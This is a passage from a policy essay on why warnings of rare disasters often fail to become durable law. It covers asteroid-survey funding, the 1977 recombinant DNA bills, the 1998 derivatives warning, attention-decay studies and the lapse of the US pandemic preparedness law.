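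Many of the asteroids not yet found are hard to see from the ground because they are dark and reflect little light, or because they approach from the direction of the Sun. An infrared telescope in space can detect the heat of dark asteroids and look much closer to the Sun. A team under the astronomer Amy Mainzer had been working on such a telescope, NEOCam, and in September 2019, only 15 months before the deadline, NASA turned it into a mission called NEO Surveyor, according to *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*.

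Funding problems then delayed the telescope again. In March 2022 the White House requested only $39.9 million for NEO Surveyor for the next fiscal year and proposed moving its launch from 2026 to 2028. That summer Congress passed a law calling for the spacecraft to be ready by March 30, 2026, "or the earliest practicable date," as Bloomberg Government's *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids* reports. Congress and the White House were still arguing over money for finding asteroids in September, when NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, showing that deflection could work.

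Congress eventually added about $50 million. Lori Glaze, then head of NASA's planetary science division, called this a huge help but said it was too little to restore the 2026 launch, according to SpaceNews. Within a few months, the same Congress had set a launch date and passed a budget too small to meet it. The Inspector General attributes the new schedule to funding constraints and says replanning the mission raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

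In a 2023 Pew survey cited by the Inspector General, six in ten Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, so public indifference doesn't explain the shortage. This fits Gilens and colleagues' finding that prevention is popular in surveys. Yet in May 2025 NASA's planetary defense office still had only one full-time civil servant overseeing it.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

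In late December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 meters across that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. In January 2025 the estimated chance passed 1%, the level at which NASA must notify other federal agencies, and NASA also informed the United Nations. The estimate peaked at about 3% in mid-February, then fell to a negligible level before the end of the month after further observations.

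A rise in the estimated chance of impact, followed by a sudden fall, is normal for an asteroid that will miss. For example, early observations might leave a line of possible positions 1.27 million kilometers long at the time of the encounter, all equally likely. If the Earth, about 12,700 kilometers wide, lies on that line, the chance of an impact is 1%. Better measurements might shorten the line to 420,000 kilometers, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next improvement leaves the Earth off the line, the chance drops to zero. If the calculations are sound, 99 of every 100 objects that reach 1% will turn out to be harmless.

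Congress responded with a House hearing that spring. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes broad bipartisan support for planetary defense and reports that NEO Surveyor was several months ahead of its committed date. The legal target would not have covered 2024 YR4, the asteroid that had been in the news, because it is less than half as wide as the 140-meter minimum.

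Any effect on the budget is hard to see. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% but still requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. Congress provided $300 million, and another $20 million for a mission to study Apophis that the White House had wanted to cancel (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

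The telescope received 13% more than the request, while NASA science as a whole received 86% more, so the telescope's increase looks like part of a general rescue of NASA science. The asteroid scare may have helped protect NEO Surveyor inside the White House, but NASA had already committed to the mission in 2022, and The Space Review quotes a NASA official at the 2025 hearing calling the mission "well-funded."

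Congress has not yet settled funding for fiscal year 2027. The House committee's bill, approved in May 2026, would provide at least $283.7 million for the telescope, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate version, released on November 12, would raise NASA's total budget slightly, to $24.9 billion, while the White House requested $18.8 billion, Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, and according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), the final decision will probably fall to the new Congress in January.

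Construction is well advanced. In October NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component. The project has lost some of its leaders and hardware staff to layoffs at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages it, according to the government auditors quoted in NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon*. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and NASA has committed to launching by June 2028. The survey should take 10 to 12 years to reach 90%, so even with the earliest launch it would meet the 2005 goal between 2037 and 2039, about 17 to 19 years late.

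## When do serious warnings fail to become law?

In 1977 Congress seemed about to regulate recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, because scientists had warned that it might create new diseases. None of the bills passed. In 1998 a financial regulator warned about derivatives traded outside exchanges, and Congress restricted her agency in response. Congress's decision not to regulate looks much better for recombinant DNA than for derivatives, because the research has caused no known epidemic, while derivatives contributed to the financial crisis of 2008.

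### A warning from the people doing the work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, with other DNA. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that step after a microbiologist telephoned to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

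Combining genes soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to join two pieces of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. After Boyer described this at a conference in June 1973, the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

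In July 1974 the Academy's committee, led by Berg, asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment: those that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) or to other viral DNA. The committee was concerned that nobody could predict how the resulting organisms would behave, though it had no evidence that anyone had created a dangerous one.

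About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide what to do next. Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, pressed for "biological containment", which meant weakening the organisms so they could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning the scientists agreed to resume work with safeguards, with four or five opposing the final statement. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. One of the opponents, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had warned about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

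NIH issued fuller guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited the riskiest experiments and assigned others to four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to an isolated facility with negative air pressure. NIH could withdraw grants from researchers who broke the rules, but the guidelines were not law and did not bind companies that used their own money.

### The bills of 1977

That gap was one reason for a federal law, and another was that cities had begun to make their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the research for seven months while a citizens' board studied it, and some Harvard scientists complained that rivals in California had overtaken them. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers therefore asked Congress for uniform national rules in the spring of 1977.

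That March, a federal committee concluded that existing laws did not cover all the research. The Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, exempted the manufacture of chemicals for scientific experiments, and the workplace safety law did not apply to state employers. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) predicted that legislation would "take final shape very soon". Members introduced 12 bills on the subject during the two-year Congress, by Fredrickson's count.

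Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill in April and then rewrote it. His version gave control to a new 11-member commission and required that six members had never worked in biological research. Representative Paul Rogers's House bill left control with the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included NIH, and added an advisory committee. Sullivan reported in *Legislating the Laboratories* that one bill allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day and the other allowed fines of up to $50,000.

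### Why none of them passed

The evidence began to change while Congress was working on the bills. In June 1977 about 50 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, into a germ that causes epidemics. Tests on human volunteers supported the view that the strain could not colonize people outside the laboratory. Specialists in infectious disease had long known that K-12 survives poorly, but Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted enough of them.

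This biological evidence was more informative than the lack of accidents, because a few quiet years are weak evidence about a rare disaster, as with the Tokai earthquake. If the bacteria couldn't live in people, that ruled out one of the main ways an epidemic could start. But the Falmouth finding covered only one strain, so it did not settle how risky it was to use other bacteria or animal viruses.

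Some of the scientists who had given the warning later withdrew it. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, Berg, Cohen and others had concluded by April 1977 that they had greatly overstated the danger. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, complained that the debate had filled laboratories with imaginary "monsters and super bugs". That summer, 277 participants at two scientific conferences signed protests against the proposed legislation. A warning that depends on expert judgment is especially vulnerable to such reversals, because legislators have no disaster to cite when the experts change their minds.

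Scientists also learned to lobby. Leaders of more than two dozen scientific societies agreed on principles for any law, and Harlyn Halvorson of the American Society for Microbiology said the House bill mostly met them. The scientists mainly opposed Kennedy's commission, which they considered an unnecessary new bureaucracy with too many non-biologists. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA", hired a representative in Washington and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities.

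The hardest dispute was over preemption, meaning whether federal law should override state and local rules. Lederberg (1977) proposed a compromise to Kennedy in which federal law would govern hazards to the whole country and local law could deal with special burdens on a community, but this did not settle the dispute. Harvard would not accept a law without a strong override, and Kennedy strongly supported cities' right to set stricter rules. By June 1978 congressional aides thought his bill would fail in the Senate without some override, and there were rumors that he might withdraw it. Both sides had wanted a law, but each may have preferred no law to the version it disliked, which would help explain why none passed.

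Stricter enforcement had a good argument in its favor. In November 1977, a Senate subcommittee questioned scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who had copied an insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists had destroyed the results and started again with another plasmid, but NIH's director learned of the lapse only when a journalist called. Nobody was harmed, and the hearing did not lead to a law.

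Meanwhile, the guidelines made a law seem less urgent. Zimmerman, a House staff member, explains in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that Congress, the White House and NIH all agreed on the guidelines as the safety standard. A law would have extended them to private laboratories and made them enforceable, but it would not have made most research safer, because most researchers already had to follow them. Zimmerman blames the failure on scientists' misunderstanding of administrative law and on the many amendments about procedure that stalled the bills. In early 1978 he described a simpler bill that would apply the guidelines to everyone for two years, with a $5,000 civil penalty. Fredrickson endorsed it, and a revised House bill got through committee, but that Congress ended before either chamber passed a bill.

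Of these causes, the new evidence probably did most to reduce the pressure for a law, and the dispute over preemption did most to prevent a compromise. The evidence can't fully explain the outcome, because the House kept working on its bill for a year after Falmouth. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) suggests that the promise of recombinant DNA may have outweighed ethical concerns. The paper cites the use of the technique to produce human insulin, but the company responsible announced this only in September 1978, when the bills were already in trouble.

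### Was Congress right not to act?

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records no new epidemic germ from three decades of this research. In 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the early fears largely unfounded, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was good, and Fredrickson himself argues that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore the later absence of disasters.

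A better argument for inaction is that rules for a fast-moving science need frequent revision. The 1976 guidelines needed changes within six months, but NIH didn't finish revising them until January 1979, because it had set no procedure for revising them and critics demanded more hearings. The new version exempted many experiments that scientists by then considered harmless. Congressional Research Service (1982) linked the guidelines' successive changes to a growing belief that the early estimates of risk had been too high. If Congress had written the 1976 rules into a statute, changing them might have taken even longer.

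This argument is stronger against Kennedy's commission than against Zimmerman's two-year bill. The bill would have let the secretary quickly exempt harmless experiments, and Congress would have had to pass a new law to make the controls permanent. Scientists who were already following the guidelines had little to fear from it.

The argument that Congress left a dangerous gap rests mainly on private companies. The National Library of Medicine states that federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories then using the technique to comply, but that seems too strong. *Regulation of Biotechnology Products* reports that NIH never had authority over most commercial biotechnology firms, and LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, describes Genentech and Eli Lilly submitting proposals voluntarily. In late 1978 the department asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration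 to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to companies. That may have encouraged cooperation, but it did not give NIH a general power to punish companies that refused.

NIH could penalize researchers who received its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorization. NIH penalized him through his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years. It could not use this penalty against a company that took no federal money, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in 2026 have the same weakness.

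NIH had a conflict of interest because it funded the research it policed. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused it of rushing to weaken the guidelines, without scientific criteria, before Congress passed a law. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposed changes predated the bills then before Congress. Maryland and New York passed laws and six municipalities adopted controls, which provided some independent oversight but covered only a small part of the country.

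Given the evidence available in 1978, Congress could reasonably reject a permanent new agency. It had a weaker case for rejecting the temporary bill, which would have cost little and covered the laboratories Congress knew least about. Even the voluntary approach slowed research, though Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee's rules together delayed it by two or three years at most.

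### Brooksley Born's questions

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. Suppose two banks agree to exchange interest payments on $100 million for a year. One pays a fixed 5%, and the other pays the market rate. If the market rate is 6%, the second bank owes the first a net $1 million. The $100 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands.

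On an exchange, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller, collects collateral from both and covers the loss if one defaults. Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts, and in the 1990s most had no clearing house. If a large dealer failed, the firms it traded with could lose money and might then be unable to pay their own trading partners. No regulator had a full record of who owed what to whom.

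Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulated futures exchanges. The CFTC had exempted many private swaps from most of its rules in 1993, and the swaps market had since grown enormously. On May 7, 1998, the CFTC published a "concept release", a list of questions about whether it should change its approach. It covered disclosure, record-keeping, capital and clearing, but proposed no rules.

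Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, objected publicly the same day. They soon asked Congress to stop the CFTC from acting. Their most serious argument was that the CFTC could cast doubt on whether swaps were legally enforceable. Under the law of the time, a futures contract traded off an exchange could be illegal and unenforceable. If the CFTC suggested that swaps might be futures, a bank that had lost money on one might go to court to avoid paying, and dealers might move their business to London. Greenspan also argued that professional traders could protect themselves, and that bank regulators already supervised the main dealers.

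The legal problem was real, but Congress could have addressed it by confirming that existing contracts were valid while still requiring dealers to report their trades and hold more collateral. Born's opponents treated the uncertainty her questions created as a more immediate danger than the risks she was asking about.

### A near miss that changed nothing

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel Prize winners, came close to collapse. It began the year with just under $5 billion of capital and about $125 billion of assets, so a fall of about 4% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. Its derivatives had a notional value of more than $1 trillion. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August, many of the fund's bets lost money at once. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden failure would damage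 markets around the world, so it brought together the fund's main creditors. Fourteen of them put in about $3.6 billion to keep the fund going.

Born told Congress that the episode was a wake-up call. It looked like the kind of near miss that had helped other warnings. But about a month after the rescue, Congress barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on private swaps until the end of March 1999. The ban was part of a huge spending bill needed to keep the government operating.

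The opponents could explain the near miss without supporting new rules for derivatives. They could argue that banks had lent too much to one reckless fund and that private firms had then paid for its rescue. A near miss shows that there is a danger, but people can still disagree about what the danger is. In this case, the officials with the most authority had already publicly opposed Born.

Born left the CFTC in June 1999. That November the president's working group on financial markets, which now included her successor, recommended exempting most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the main futures law. In October 2000 the House voted 377 to 4 for a bill based largely on this advice. Congress then added a revised version, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, to another large spending bill, which President Clinton signed that December.

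The act removed most private financial derivatives between such parties from the CFTC's jurisdiction and sharply limited the Securities and Exchange Commission's powers over swaps based on securities. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts unenforceable. Preemption of state and local laws had divided Congress for more than a year over recombinant DNA, but it caused little trouble here because no city had a moratorium on swaps and few voters knew what swaps were.

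### What happened after 2000

The notional value of over-the-counter derivatives rose from about $80 trillion at the end of 1998 to roughly $670 trillion in mid-2008, according to the Bank for International Settlements. These totals greatly exaggerate potential losses, as the $100 million swap above shows, but they indicate how much business took place outside exchanges.

The insurer AIG became the clearest example of the danger. It had sold credit default swaps, derivatives in which the seller promises to pay if a loan or bond defaults. Many covered securities backed by American home loans. When those securities fell in value, the swap buyers demanded collateral that AIG did not have. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $180 billion.

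Born had been right that a private market with little reporting and inadequate collateral could threaten the financial system, but her inquiry might not have prevented the crisis. She had not yet proposed rules, the market for credit default swaps was still small in 1998, and bad mortgages would have caused large losses even without derivatives. In 2011, the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 act a key turning point, but all four of its Republican appointees dissented and gave deregulation much less weight.

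In July 2010 Congress reversed much of the act through Dodd-Frank, the financial reform whose later weakening Fehsenfeld describes. The new law required many standard swaps to pass through clearing houses and made traders report their swaps to databases that regulators could access. Dealers had to register and meet capital and collateral requirements. Several of these measures addressed questions that Born had raised 12 years earlier, but the law is not warning-driven because Congress adopted it after a disaster.

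### What two failures can show

Both warnings came from insiders and concerned activities that most legislators could not judge for themselves. In each case, a well-organized profession argued that it could manage the risk and that clumsy rules would send valuable work elsewhere. In place of a law, scientists had the NIH guidelines, and bankers had the supervision that Greenspan said was sufficient.

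The substitutes for legislation differed greatly in quality. The NIH guidelines set specific requirements for each kind of experiment, and NIH could take away a grant. Bank supervision gave regulators only a partial view of the swaps market, and AIG's swaps business was not a bank. Studies of *E. coli* made the feared epidemic seem less likely, and many of the scientists who had warned of it changed their minds. The hedge fund's near-collapse, by contrast, supported Born's warning, and she stood by it, but the officials who disagreed with her outranked her.

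Lobbying alone doesn't explain either result, because CFC makers also lobbied hard and still lost. The ozone clause passed in August 1977, in the same Congress that failed to pass a recombinant DNA law, and Rogers's subcommittee worked on both. But the ozone clause was a few pages in a long revision of the Clean Air Act that had many other supporters, and it gave the job to an existing agency. The recombinant DNA bills had to pass on their own, and legislators had to agree on a new system of control. The derivatives provisions were attached to spending bills, which suggests that a warning's chance of becoming law depends partly on what other legislation is moving through Congress at the time.

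Two famous cases show that a near miss does not always lead to protection and a warning that produces no law has not necessarily failed. The scientists' moratorium and the NIH guidelines, for example, changed how laboratories worked. The cases can't show how often serious warnings fail, or whether Congress usually ignores the ones that turn out to be right, because both became national controversies, unlike most failed warnings.

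## How fast does attention fade, and what happens to the laws left behind?

After a serious flood, the number of flood insurance policies in an American community rises by about 9%, then takes roughly a decade to fall back. This is one of the few measurements of how quickly people lose interest in a rare disaster, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for warnings. Laws can last much longer than interest, because a statute stays in force until the legislature changes it. But Congress has to approve much federal spending every year, and some laws have a sunset clause, which ends the law or its funding on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

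A law prompted by a warning can therefore lose its effect in several ways. It can stay in force but get too little money, like the 2005 asteroid law, whose deadline NASA missed. It can expire under a sunset clause, as parts of the main US pandemic law did in 2023. The legislature can also repeal it, as Oregon did in 2019 with a law that kept new schools out of tsunami zones.

### Five stages of public attention

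The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public interest in most important domestic problems rises and falls in a regular order, whether or not the problem itself changes:

1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. In the stage of "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", dramatic events or something else make people notice, and they expect a quick solution.
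3. People then realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Drivers, for example, cause much of the smog they complain about.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged, anxious or bored, and usually another problem is just reaching the second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, interest stays low, with occasional revivals. However, the agencies and programs created in the meantime almost always survive.

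Downs thought this course applied mainly to problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to stay in the news. Pandemics and asteroids fit this description poorly because they threaten nearly everyone and are exciting. A forecast makes the third stage harder because people learn what prevention would cost before they have suffered any harm.

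His example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed in 1972. Within three years a new agency had replaced it, and Congress abolished the replacement in 1981. But a program can outlive the agency that created it. Head Start, a preschool program that the office launched in 1965, still exists.

### What a burst of attention can leave behind

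Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones place much more emphasis on what survives after attention fades. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium starts from the fact that Congress can seriously consider only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to small communities of officials, committee members and interest groups. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* argues that these communities usually keep policy stable through negative feedback, in which pressure from one side provokes pressure from the other.

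Occasionally a subject attracts outsiders, and each new participant draws in others. This positive feedback can produce large changes quickly. The newcomers may set up an agency or give an existing one new duties. When Congress turns to something else, the subject goes back to a specialist community, but one with different members and different rules. Crime is the main example in True, Jones and Baumgartner's chapter in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and inflation-adjusted federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together.

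Both theories accept that institutions can outlive the public's interest. Downs expected a surviving program to have far less money than it would need to solve the problem, while Baumgartner and Jones expect a lasting change in who makes the decisions. The ozone clause of 1977 fits Baumgartner and Jones's account well, because it survived several years of official indifference and then gave an environmental group grounds to sue.

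*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's claim that a problem gets more attention after its peak than before it. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization, and grouped them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. They report that in five areas, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

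This result is weaker than it looks. The first "decade" in the data lasts less than seven years and the last one more than twelve, so the totals are hard to compare. In defense, international affairs and welfare, activity per year was higher after the peak, but in transportation and housing it was lower. Education, one of the study's five areas, was busiest in the last decade of the data, so there is no later period to compare. The study also counts abolishing an organization as activity. It therefore gives some support to the idea that governments stay involved in a subject, but doesn't show that their programs survive.

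### Headlines and hearings

*The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) examined how attention passes from the news to Congress. It compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006, month by month across 16 domestic topics. The analysis adjusted for public concern and for the hearings Congress had already held.

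They looked closely at "media storms", in which coverage of a subject grew to at least two and a half times the previous week's level, filled at least a fifth of the front page and lasted a week or more. They found 61 domestic storms. More coverage of a topic generally preceded more hearings on it, and each additional story was associated with a larger increase in hearings during a storm than at other times. Hearings on a topic in one month also made further hearings on it more likely the next month.

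This puts most forecasts at a disadvantage, because the media storms that Walgrave and colleagues mention as examples, including those over Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting, all followed actual events. Ten articles about a possible earthquake, spread over ten years, will probably have less effect on Congress than ten in the same week. However, the study can't fully separate the effect of the coverage from that of the events, since Congress would surely have held hearings on Katrina even with less newspaper coverage.

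Hearings also don't necessarily lead to laws. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) describes an earlier study by Wolfe in which media coverage affected how fast bills moved through Congress but had no direct effect on whether they passed.

### The half-life of a flood

Unlike these studies, *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) measures how long concern lasts after a particular event, in this case a flood. It uses records of every federal flood insurance policy in the United States. Homeowners decide each year whether to keep their insurance, and a flood does not change the price, because the federal program sets its rates nationally. A sudden increase in policies therefore probably means that people think another flood is more likely than they did before.

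The most detailed part of the study covers 1990 to 2007, when 92% of the counties examined had at least one flood that the president declared a disaster. Gallagher identified the communities that had actually suffered damage and compared the change in their insurance coverage with changes elsewhere in the same state and year. Policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and were 9% above their earlier level a year later. The increase then shrank steadily until, after nine years, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern repeated when a second flood hit the same community.

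Such a decline can be described by its half-life, the time a quantity takes to fall by half if it shrinks by the same proportion each year. The share left after *t* years is (½)^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of three years, an increase of 9% would fall to 4.5% after three years, 2.25% after six and about 1.1% after nine. The actual decline was roughly like this, although Gallagher doesn't report a half-life and the decline may not have followed such a smooth curve. At this rate, 63% of the extra concern would remain at the end of a two-year Congress and 31% after five years, a common interval for renewing federal programs.

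Attention has faded at very different rates after other floods. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that after one storm the increase in insurance disappeared within three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it. This may be because people outside the zone had believed they were safe and learned of a new risk, while people inside were only reminded of one they already knew.

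The reason concern fades is also uncertain. Residents may forget the flood, or those who remember it may move away and be replaced by newcomers who know nothing about it. Gallagher found that flood insurance coverage fell faster in growing communities, which supports the second explanation, but found no clear difference between counties with high and low migration. Both explanations could apply to a legislature, since its members can forget and can be replaced in elections.

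All these increases followed real floods. The closest comparison to a warning comes from communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. Their insurance coverage rose by about a third as much, and the effect lasted six years. Most of these homeowners had presumably seen the flood only on the news, but they had still seen film of flooded houses, which a forecast can't provide. Attention to a warning might fade faster if nothing followed it, although new evidence, such as rising cases abroad, could revive it.

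Whether a law fades as insurance coverage does depends on what happens if people do nothing. A homeowner who forgets to renew loses the insurance, and a program that relies on annual appropriations can lose its money in much the same way, but a permanent legal duty stays in force without renewal. Gallagher suggests that longer policies or automatic renewal could preserve the higher coverage seen after a flood, but cautions that some people may buy too much insurance in the first place. Legislatures face the same choice when deciding how long a law passed in alarm should last.

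### What the bird flu warnings bought

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected fewer than 150 people worldwide by the end of 2005, but about half of them had died. Scientists feared it would evolve to pass easily from person to person. That September David Nabarro, the new United Nations coordinator for the disease, said a pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million people. On November 1 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency funds.

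Congress provided $3.8 billion within two months and another $2.3 billion the following June, together about 86% of the request. No flu pandemic had struck the United States since 1968, so this is one of the clearest cases of a legislature paying to prepare for a forecast disaster. But the deaths in Asia were a near miss, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown that seeming unprepared could hurt a president politically.

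The money came in bursts, as the table below shows. The third column gives each sum in 2020 prices, adjusted using the consumer price index.

| Date | Emergency funding | In 2020 prices | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | $3.8 billion | $5.0 billion | Warnings about bird flu |
| June 2006 | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion | Warnings about bird flu |
| June 2009 | $7.65 billion | $9.2 billion | H1N1 flu pandemic under way |
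| March 2020 | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion | First of several COVID-19 laws |

In early 2009 the House included $900 million for pandemic flu in its economic stimulus bill. Some senators wanted a smaller bill and objected that the item had little to do with creating jobs. Congress dropped it in February. Two months later doctors identified the first American cases of H1N1, a new flu strain that had spread from Mexico, and Congress then approved more than eight times the original $900 million. H1N1 was much milder than people had feared, and another long period of modest funding followed.

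Annual funding changed more gradually. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress greatly expanded federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. The grants then fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a cut of 28% in cash but about 50% after inflation. That decline took 18 years, far longer than a flood's effect on insurance lasts. Congress seldom removes a program once it is in the budget, but inflation can greatly reduce the value of its funding without anyone voting for a large cut.

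COVID-19 did not reverse this. By 2024 the grants had risen to $735 million, but that could buy about 10% less than the grants in 2020. In 2022 President Joe Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics and other biological threats, and Congress did not provide it.

Supplies also need regular spending. During the 2009 pandemic the national stockpile distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, the masks that protect health workers from airborne germs. The government had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived, even though the stockpile still had a legal mandate.

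The law that provided the first bird flu money also contained the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, which has lasted much better. It lets the health secretary protect companies that make or distribute vaccines, drugs and other emergency products from most lawsuits. Vaccine makers' fear of lawsuits had delayed the 1976 swine flu program. The act has no expiry date, and the secretary invoked it for COVID-19 in 2020. The act also created a fund to compensate people injured by these products, but Congress initially put no money into it.

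The companies' protection was easier to sustain because it needed no annual vote and benefited an industry with good lobbyists. The compensation fund had neither advantage. Both parts of the act came from the same warning and passed on the same day, so fading attention alone can't explain why Congress treated them so differently.

### A pandemic law that lapsed after a pandemic

In December 2006 Congress passed a broader law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA). It created the federal office that coordinates preparation for health emergencies, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). It also created an agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have few buyers in normal times. Other provisions cover emergency medical teams, the national stockpile and the protection of children and older people (Catherine Murphy, *The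 Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, 2026).

PAHPA was only partly a response to bird flu. The "all hazards" in its name include terrorism and hurricanes, both of which had recently killed many Americans. That breadth probably helped it pass and gave it supporters who cared little about influenza.

Many of its provisions had expiry dates, a reasonable precaution in a law based on forecasts that may turn out to be wrong. Expiry dates also force Congress to reconsider rules it might otherwise leave alone for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) notes that Congress renewed the law in 2013 and 2019, each time updating it in response to recent health emergencies. Both renewals came after the previous authorizations had run out.

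The third renewal was due by September 30, 2023. If concern about COVID-19 had a half-life of three years, plenty should have remained, and supporters had called renewal essential. But the pandemic had made public health much more controversial. PharmaVoice reported that a minimal version of the bill cleared a House subcommittee on a party-line vote, while members argued over what else to include. In Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023), Representative Chip Roy, a member of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, worried that a catchall spending bill could increase the federal government's power to promote vaccines. Axios (2024) reported that disputes over drug shortages and repeated government funding deadlines also hindered renewal.

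Downs's theory doesn't explain this failure very well. It predicts boredom, but the disaster had left many members with strong and conflicting opinions about what the government had done. They argued about vaccines when considering a law that had previously passed with support from both parties.

In November 2023, more than 100 organizations asked Congress for a five-year renewal, according to the American Hospital Association. Congress instead extended several provisions a few months at a time, to January 2024, then to the end of 2024, and then to September 30, 2025. In January 2026, ASPR (2026) said Congress was considering a third renewal. That March, Reiling (2026) wrote that many of the authorities still depended on temporary extensions.

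ASPR still exists despite the lapse, and Congress can keep funding programs after their authorization expires, as it often does. But other provisions grant officials specific powers that end on a set date unless Congress extends them. One lets states temporarily reassign staff paid through federal health grants, which is useful when an epidemic overwhelms a health department.

Short extensions also preserve the old law, so Congress puts off deciding how to change it in response to COVID-19. Each extension gives opponents another opportunity to block the provisions or demand something in return.

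Laws with sunset clauses don't always end this way. The Diet has kept extending Japan's 1980 earthquake subsidies. They pay for visible local projects, which gives mayors and governors a reason to ask for more. PAHPA also sends money to states and hospitals, but many of its benefits are plans, research and powers that nobody sees until an emergency.

### Oregon lets schools back into the tsunami zone

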